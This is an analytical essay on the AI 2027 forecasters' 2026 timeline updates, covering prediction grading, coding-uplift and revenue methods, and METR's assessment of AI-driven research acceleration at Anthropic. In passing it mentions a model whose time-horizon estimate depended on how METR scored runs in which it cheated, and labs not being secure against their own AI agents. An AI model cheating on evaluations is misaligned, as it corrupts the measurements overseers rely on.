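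The worst miss in August was public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen. The forecasters wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter on the forum copy of Lifland and colleagues' analysis trusted the survey more, since people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Another argument was that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. One of the forecasters accepted this and said that the group perhaps should have left the category out, which would have raised the average and made the forecast look more accurate. The argument is right, but forecasters who remove an irrelevant metric only after it has done badly will tend to get flattering averages. They can avoid this by deciding which predictions are about speed before the results come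 in.

### Predictions that the multiplier leaves out

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on pace. Agents were impressive but unreliable, few ordinary people used them, and coding agents were changing how programmers worked. The two men admitted that some of the predictions were easy, such as companies training models to follow a written list of rules, which they were already doing when the story came out. They also thought the story overstated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it put at 3 to 9 months, whereas they thought the real lead among American companies was at most 2 months.

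The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and works hard to acquire computing power. The group had seen no sign of this by August 2026, and thought it would probably have heard if it had happened. The story was closer on how far China was behind, which it put at about six months. The two published versions of the August update put the real gap at about 7 and about 4 months, and the version with the lower figure says it may be too low, because there seemed to be no Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview. By this point in the story, the leading company has also secured itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The group did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

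None of these missed predictions lowers the multiplier. That may be reasonable for predicting when AI will automate coding, but governments also read the scenario as a story about rivalry and security. Someone planning an agreement with China would learn more from the merger that didn't happen than from OpenAI's revenue.

### From a pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues turn the pace into a date with one line of arithmetic:

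date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

The story begins a quarter of the way through 2025, and the formula places the Automated Coder 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years, until the middle of 2027. In the story, the company has a superhuman coder in March 2027. The formula may use January because an Automated Coder is slightly easier to build. The table shows the results for both starting assumptions.

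| Pace | If the story's date is January 2027 | If it is March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The formula assumes that the average pace so far will continue, but the group expects growth in training compute and staff to slow. In February it used the AI Futures Model to account for this, which moved the start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August calculation doesn't include this correction, so its mid-2027 date isn't comparable with February's corrected date. Kokotajlo gave the August result little weight and moved his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier in response.

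The rest of the story poses a larger difficulty. By mid-August 2026, 16 months had passed, which at 75% of the story's pace covers about 12 months of it. In the remaining 9 months, AI starts to speed up research substantially, reaching a factor of 1.9 by the end of the story's 2026. Revenue and data centres can stay on schedule without that speed-up. A forecaster who extends the average assumes that the speed-up will arrive on the same stretched schedule as everything else, even though it has so far lagged well behind most of the other metrics.

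### Were the early predictions too easy?

A pace below 100% is no embarrassment to the group, because the story was faster than its members' median forecasts. One of them, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, said that it was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed. By the same formula, a median of mid-2028, in line with Kokotajlo's at the time, implies a constant pace of 54%, and a median of mid-2030, in line with Lifland's, implies 33%. The real world has so far moved faster than either of those. (Neither man expected a constant pace, so this is only a rough comparison.)

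Sceptics have a stronger reason to be unimpressed. As a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out, hardly anyone found the predictions for 2025 radical when they came out, and even a determined critic would probably have predicted something similar. Another said his own expectations didn't diverge much from the story until the beginning of 2027, when the story has AI carrying on AI research with little human help. Suppose a sceptic gives the fast story a 20% chance, and thinks results as close to the predictions as those of 2025 had a 70% chance if the story was true and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Seeing those results should raise their 20% to about 23%.

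Newman similarly wrote on Second Thoughts that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something more complicated do not diverge in their predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the two views before then, and Newman changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Lifland's position is more useful for choosing indicators, but he and Kokotajlo also doubted that there would be high confidence by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

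The two sides can also accept the same measurement and draw opposite conclusions from it. Kokotajlo regards revenue as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Newman thinks it is extraordinary for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores imply, which suggests to him that the scores exaggerate what the systems can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that people with longer timelines needn't expect slower benchmark progress, because they may think benchmarks matter less. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example.

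Stories also tend to predict events too early because of how people write them. If a forecaster gives every step its most likely duration, the total will usually be too short, since a step can overrun by far more than it can finish early. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 5 and a 20% chance of taking 9. Adding the most likely durations gives 15 months, but the average total is 24, and the chance of finishing in 15 is only 3%. Lifland replied that the group had not simply chosen the most likely event at each point, but had also aimed for a story that was plausible as a whole, and that most members thought 2027 or 2028 was the single most likely year for a superhuman coder.

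Several of these arguments would be easier to settle if someone with longer timelines wrote an equally detailed story. The reader who checked the August predictions knew of no rival forecasts for the same benchmarks and wanted a story that ran to 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does part of this. It gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, criticises the company for making no intermediate predictions, and works out what the path to 2027 would have to look like. A sceptic could do the same for a date they believe in, using the metrics that the group already tracks. The two stories should differ most on how much AI speeds up research, and both sides would need to agree on how to measure that before the results came in.

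## Changing the tracked indicator in 2026

The AI 2027 group committed itself to the many predictions in its story. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a shorter list of four kinds of evidence that would change his forecast.

| What he would watch | How he would respond | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends, especially the time horizon | Shorten his forecast if they kept their pace or sped up | They kept their pace, but the newest models outgrew METR's tasks |
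| Coding uplift | Refit the model, or rebuild it around uplift, once there was a reliable trend | The group refitted the model in August, mostly from surveys and personal estimates |
| AI revenue | Shorten if it grew fourfold or more in 2026, lengthen if it grew twofold or less | OpenAI's had reportedly grown about 3.5-fold in nine months |
| How far an AI's results improve as it works longer | Possibly a big change in either direction | The August revision has no figure for it |

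The benchmark trends did not slow. The longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart more than doubled between February and May 2026, to 3.1 hours. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the earlier trend of about 15 points a year. By Kokotajlo's rule, these results counted towards shorter timelines.

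Weaker evidence from revenue pointed the same way. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. If that is right, revenue was growing faster than fourfold a year.

Kokotajlo wanted to know how AI performs over longer working times, how far it was from the human pattern, and whether it was getting closer. People usually keep making progress on a hard problem when they get more time, whereas an AI may do well for an hour and then stall. The August revision doesn't mention the question, so readers can't tell whether he found no data or no longer thought it mattered.

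He had said in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than the time horizon if someone had run a high-quality uplift study every six months for the past few years. No such series existed by August 2026, but the group still switched its main indicator to uplift, largely because the time horizon had become so hard to use.

### How the time horizon wore out

In April, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. By August, it wrote that the trend had "huge weaknesses". One was that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's requirement was then one year of work, and Lifland's last published figure was 125 years. From a horizon of 3.1 hours, one year is 9.3 doublings away and 125 years is 16.3, which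 would take 37 and 65 months at 4 months per doubling.

A superexponential curve shrinks that difference, but people also disagreed strongly about the curve. A forecaster therefore had to take a position on the threshold, the curve or both, and no measurement available in 2026 could show who was right.

METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Its chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", the point beyond which measurements are unreliable. In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at 4 months per doubling.

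Kokotajlo had anticipated this. Each doubling of task length makes it more expensive to build tasks and pay people to attempt them, and in December he worried that METR would more or less have given up by 2027. If that happened, nobody could tell whether horizons were growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity, which is what people who assume different curves disagree about.

He had noticed problems in the existing measurements too. The people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. METR also fits one smooth curve to each model's results, so a model that gets better at short tasks and worse at none can end up with a shorter horizon. The extra successes make the curve steeper and can move its 50% point towards shorter tasks.

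### Extrapolating coding uplift

A coding uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed up software engineers at all, so the group extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles in a fixed period,

months to AC = doubling time × log2( (uplift at AC − 1) / (present uplift − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at the AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the online calculator that Lifland and colleagues published with the forecast gives May 2028.

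The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

| Change | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift of 32x at the AC | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 |

All of these alternatives have some support. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x at the AC in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The other values come from the trials and staff surveys compared in the next part.

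The threshold matters least here. Raising it to 100x would delay the AC only as much as lowering the present uplift to 1.2x. Under the old method, though, the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's thresholds could shift the AC by more than two years. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies everything else. Each halving of the present gain delays the AC by one doubling time, and estimates of that gain range from almost nothing to threefold.

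The present uplift is therefore the most important quantity to measure, preferably several times with the same method. Repeated measurements would also give the doubling time, even if every survey exaggerated the gain by the same factor. A threefold exaggeration would still make the forecast date about 8 months too early if the doubling time is 5 months.

This change helps people who are trying to settle a disagreement, because the level of uplift is a fact about companies operating now, while arguments about the horizon requirement were about AI that didn't exist. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the level of uplift a particularly tractable crux. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, would substantially shorten his timelines if uplift turned out to be much higher than he expected. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs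 if it were much lower, and that people more sceptical than him would change theirs somewhat if they saw credible internal measurements.

A commenter on the August revision raised a more basic objection. The commenter argued that speeding people up, by however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them, so evidence of AI working independently should count for much more. The model's own equation for combining coding tasks supports this. Under that equation, if unlimited AI did 86% of the tasks and people did the other 14%, coding labour would increase 20-fold, before the model's discount for coders working in parallel. A measured uplift of 20x would therefore not prove that a company could do without its engineers. The full model reaches an AC by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Most people who expect an AC would accept that assumption, but uplift data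 can't confirm it.

### What trials can measure

In principle, randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, an uplift of about 1.2x, and by 4% for the 47 new developers, an uplift of about 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, for which the uplift formula is undefined because it would take the logarithm of a negative number.

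METR considers this second set of results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, which are the tasks with the highest uplift. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

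Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound. That is reasonable for August 2026, because AI had improved a lot since the trial and METR's main biases lower the estimate. But the trial needs people to work without AI, and fewer will agree to do so as AI becomes more helpful. Uplift could therefore become unmeasurable by this method at about the time forecasters most want to measure it, much as the time horizon did.

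METR has suggested alternatives, such as shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It has also tried analysing transcripts of people's work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to review 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the same successful results by hand. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff had spent gave savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

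These figures are soft upper limits on uplift. People use the agent where they expect it to help, so the figures leave out everything else they do. A researcher who codes with AI for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings gets through 20 hours' worth of work in 8, a total uplift of 2.5x. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member whose output METR checked, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time the output would have taken by hand.

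### What surveys add

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display much faster than usual, but the display may hardly matter to the project. The median worker reported a 3x increase in speed and, depending on the wording, a 1.4x to 2x increase in value. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the AC is 16 months away if the increase is 3x and 28 months away if it is 1.4x, so the choice of question alone changes the forecast by a year.

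METR thinks value is closer to what modellers of AI research need, because it reflects how much each person contributes to progress. But it doubts both sets of answers. The developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so those who did may not be typical.

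The survey contains a forecast that nobody seems to have put into the formula. On the same wording of the question, the median respondent reported an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The gain (the uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months, but respondents expected it to reach only 1.5 a year later, a doubling time of about 20 months. At the slower rate, the AC would be more than seven years away. Kokotajlo's August values imply an uplift of about 3.6x in March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would help to show which forecast was more accurate, although most of them do not work at leading AI companies.

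Anthropic has the right people to ask, and has published several surveys of its staff with its models:

| Model and date | Staff estimate | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | median 1.25x | drawn from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | median 2x, mean above 3x | fewer than 20 heavy users |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | median 2x, mean 2.5x | 16 people |
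| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | geometric mean 4x | about 130 people, in a poll on the company's chat system |

The AI Futures Project estimated the doubling time from the first and last rows. The gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in about seven months, which is 3.6 doublings of about 2 months each. But Mythos Preview was more capable than the long-term trend in Anthropic's models would predict for its release date. The group adjusted for this by using the date when the trend would have reached that capability, which raised its estimate of the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

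The group admits that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration has been increasing. It may well have been, because as agents improve, people hand them more work that they would otherwise have skipped, which raises speed more than value. The two surveys also asked different groups of people, and a median is not directly comparable with a geometric mean. The medians show no growth between November and February. Kokotajlo sensibly chose 5 months instead of 3.5, but he did so partly by deferring to the impressions of Lifland and Greenblatt, so his figure is not really a measurement either.

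Others have doubted the level as well. In a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 were inflated, and complained that if the figures were true, the company had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. In its safety report on Mythos Preview, which included the survey, Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed to double the overall pace of progress, since research also needs chips and good ideas, but Greenblatt disputed this.

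### Greenblatt's estimate and the merged code

Greenblatt's estimate comes from judgement rather than a trial or a survey. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x by the time of writing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, preferred this to Anthropic's 4x and reported that the AI Futures team had a similar estimate. Greenblatt's two numbers imply that the gain rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in about three months, which is a doubling time of 5 months, the same as Kokotajlo's. This is weak confirmation, because Kokotajlo had taken Greenblatt's opinion into account.

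Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from the amount of code merged, which is easier to count. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. All of them gave an uplift above 2x for researchers' work as a whole. If that is right, uplift on the coding itself should be higher still, and Kokotajlo's 2x would be too low. But the result depends mostly on the assumption about lines of code, and AI often writes longer code than a person would. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

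Extrapolating each estimate from the date it was made makes the evidence easier to compare. The dates below are based on Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time and 20x threshold, with the trial treated as a measurement from November 2025.

| Estimate | Uplift | Likely error | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, new developers | 1.04x | too low | July 2029 |
| METR's trial, returning developers | 1.2x | too low | August 2028 |
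| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4x to 2x | probably too high | December 2027 to July 2028 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.6x | unknown | May 2028 |
| METR's survey, speed | 3x | too high | July 2027 |
| Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4x | too high | May 2027 |

Disagreement about the level of uplift moves the AC date by about two years, even when everyone accepts the same growth rate and threshold. The estimates with the most obvious faults are at the two ends, and they err in opposite directions, so a date around the first half of 2028 is a fair reading of this method. That date isn't precise, since with a doubling time of 7 months instead of 5, Greenblatt's figure would give early 2029.

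### Using revenue

The group also added a method based on revenue. In December it had tried a crude version, which started from the leading companies' revenue of about $20 billion and assumed 4.1-fold growth a year. On that assumption, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The August version ties revenue to capability and replaces the $100 trillion endpoint with a lower one, the revenue the group would expect a company to have when it first has an AC.

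To do this, the group needed a scale for capability, and now shows ECI by default. Effective compute had always depended on such a scale, because someone has to decide when an algorithm that uses less compute has produced the same ability. ECI combines many benchmarks, so it can keep rising when one of them becomes too easy for models. The group assumes that ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and set the line so that the best AI in August had an ECI of 161 and was improving by 15 points a year.

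So far, the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which gives

future revenue = present revenue × 10^( (future ECI − present ECI) / 15 )

If ECI kept rising by 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The group expects a slowdown soon, and its median for the present rate is 5- to 7-fold growth a year. The formula depends on ECI rather than the date, so the forecast changes if data centres take longer to build or AI speeds up research.

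Revenue is money that customers actually pay, so using it avoids relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. But revenue can also rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns more on each sale, and the formula ignores both. The revenue threshold for an AC is again a guess, and at 5- to 7-fold annual growth, every tenfold increase in that threshold delays the forecast by 14 to 17 months. The revenue method therefore has a milder form of the weakness that made the group unhappy with the time horizon.

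### Combining the three methods

Each method sets how capable an AI must be to count as an AC, and the rest of the AI Futures Model calculates when AI will reach that level. For the time horizon and revenue, the group extends the trend to a chosen threshold. For uplift, the group enters the present level and growth rate, and the model's equations for automating coding determine the rest. In the full model, uplift doubles faster as the AC approaches, so this model can give an earlier date than the simple formula.

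The forecasters then mix the results. In symbols, the chance of an AC by date t is

P(t) = w₁ × P_uplift(t) + w₂ × P_horizon(t) + w₃ × P_revenue(t)

where the weights w add up to 1 and each forecaster chooses their own. The group gives uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. It concedes that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and a more direct test of coding ability than revenue.

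After their usual adjustments, the three forecasters gave these dates for the AC, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Since April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had each moved about half a year earlier. The medians were still about two years apart, and the two disagreed much more about the later years. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to an AC arriving after April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%.

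A reader of the forum version pointed out that the two men's forecasts were no longer converging and asked which milestones might resolve the difference. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning but did not name any milestones.

### Is the agreement reassuring?

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident in the result. The group called the agreement "somewhat encouraging".

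He has a point, since the indicators could easily have conflicted, as they did in early 2025. Horizons were growing quickly then, but METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, so extrapolating the horizons would have given a date while extrapolating the trial result would have given none. By August 2026 people were paying for AI, reporting that it helped and seeing it complete longer tasks, which makes it less likely that the benchmark results are misleading.

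But the three methods share too much for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. They all use the same forecasts of chips, staff and software progress, and Halstead noted that nobody had updated the data on these inputs since December. If the forecasts are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Much of the evidence also depends on coding agents, because METR's tasks are mostly about software, uplift is about programmers, and coding tools have been a large part of the growth in sales.

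Suppose, using invented numbers, that each method's date typically misses by 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would typically miss by about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would miss by about 11 months, so the extra methods would add very little.

The same people also chose the thresholds for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. A forecaster who already expects an AC in about two years will probably find revenue, time horizon and uplift thresholds plausible if they look about two years away, even without calculating anything. Lifland used the same methods and data as Kokotajlo, but his median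 was more than two years later. Some of that gap comes from his allowance for mistakes in the model, but forecasters can clearly reach different dates from the same data.

A better test would be for different people to choose the threshold for each method before anyone saw a date. The forecasters could also have published the uplift, revenue and horizon that each method implied for the next few months, so that a wrong prediction would show which method to trust less.

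When the methods agree, mixing them doesn't make a forecast more confident, because the average of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them. Kokotajlo added his extra confidence afterwards. Halstead instead lowered the probabilities he got from the model, to allow for whatever it left out. He cut the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

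Halstead's caution was the better response because the three methods had so much in common, though the surprise that followed pointed towards faster progress. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a new METR report that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, this had a probability of less than 4%.

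## November 2026: evidence the model had thought unlikely

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher into 2027.

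### What METR measured

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what the team could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, surveys of staff, counts of code changes and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

The main public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

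METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some members of the team disagreed.

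The estimate depends heavily on a few models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

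Mowshowitz thinks that, with public models alone, people could still argue that scores had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He and METR both think the unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted quite well. If that is right, progress sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

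### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, not by working alone.

In informal Slack polls at the company, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

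In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the case that AI was responsible for the acceleration that began in late 2025. On this argument, more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check the argument. There is also a precedent against it.

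The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), points out that the scores of OpenAI's models also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and continued at that rate. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. The scores of Anthropic's models began a similar faster rise in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this isn't the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

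This is a strong objection because OpenAI's faster rate lasted without much help from AI agents. Applying METR's 1.9 to the whole industry would also count much the same speed-up twice. Growth in the best score across all companies sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI.

METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It also warns that the AECI focuses on tasks with easily verified results. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. METR could therefore be wrong in either direction. Outsiders can't see the evidence that persuaded most of the team that AI is now the main cause.

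### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, and AI has not sped up the growth of compute. If s is the share of past progress that came from software, then

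overall pace = s × software pace + (1 − s) × 1

where a pace of 1 is the historical rate. To get an overall pace of 2, software has to improve 3 times as fast if s is a half, or 2.5 times as fast if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the total speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the pace with the same compute therefore takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the uplift is now tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one.

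She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. The match adds little, given how weak METR considers the polls. But if coding uplift were 10x, Kokotajlo's August formula would put the Automated Coder (AC) about five months away instead of 21, because the gain would only have to rise from 9 to 19.

### From METR's estimate to 1.7

The AI Futures Model doesn't use the AECI directly, but it does calculate how much AI is speeding up progress at any date. Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it 1.72 times as fast. (The 1.7 in the Haiku document is a different quantity, since it covers every cause.)

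The same arithmetic gives 1.24x if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6x if it is 3. METR would not have been surprised by either, so the result could be fairly ordinary or far more extreme than the forecasters assumed.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that an overall pace of 1.7x was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In the story, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of progress, that speed-up makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. Reaching 1.7x overall would require speeding up software research 2.4-fold. In the group's February grading, AI's speed-up of research had lagged further behind the story than any other metric.

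The forecasts moved much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers unnecessary, before 2029. By November, all the authors thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's report also brought the forecasters' predictions closer together. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland had disagreed by more than two years about when the AC, an earlier milestone, would arrive. They cite many influences on their new forecasts but name METR's report as the largest, so one outside measurement seems to have reduced their disagreement more than eleven months with a shared model did.

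### Filtering the simulations

The group also reran the AI Futures Model to account for the new evidence. They kept the equations and the August parameter distributions, simulated many possible histories, discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate, and based the new forecast on the rest. Davidson had similarly discarded runs in which AI had already automated too much of the economy.

Seven invented histories show how this works:

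| Invented history | AI-caused pace, May 2026 | AI-caused pace, November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2040 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2035 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2032 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2029 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.70 | January 2027 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.70 | March 2027 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.70 | September 2027 |

The median date across all seven histories is 2029. Keeping only those with a pace of 1.7 in November leaves numbers 5, 6 and 7, and the median moves to March 2027. This filter favours combinations of parameters that produce fast progress early, so the median moves without anyone changing a parameter by hand.

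The real filter moved the median SAR date to February 2027. The group then added its estimate that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. This moved the date later, even though 1.2x was itself a sign that AI was helping, because most of the histories that reached 1.7x in November had a lower figure in May, so their speed-up had grown faster. In the table, the added requirement leaves only history 7 and moves the date from March to September. Between May and November, the gain over normal progress grows 14-fold in history 5 but only 3.5-fold in history 7.

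### Why a forecast from so few runs is fragile

If the group had run 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive it had, fewer than 400 (4%) would have reached an AI-caused pace of 1.7 in November. The May requirement would have removed some of those. Running more simulations would make the median steadier but would not solve the main problems.

The surviving runs combine unusual values of several parameters, so the new forecast depends on the far ends of distributions that people had chosen mostly by judgement. People had little reason to think carefully about those ends when the forecast depended mostly on the middle. For example, lowering the top of the range for the effect of unlimited coding labour from 201-fold to 50-fold might hardly have moved the August median, but could change which runs reach 1.7x by November.

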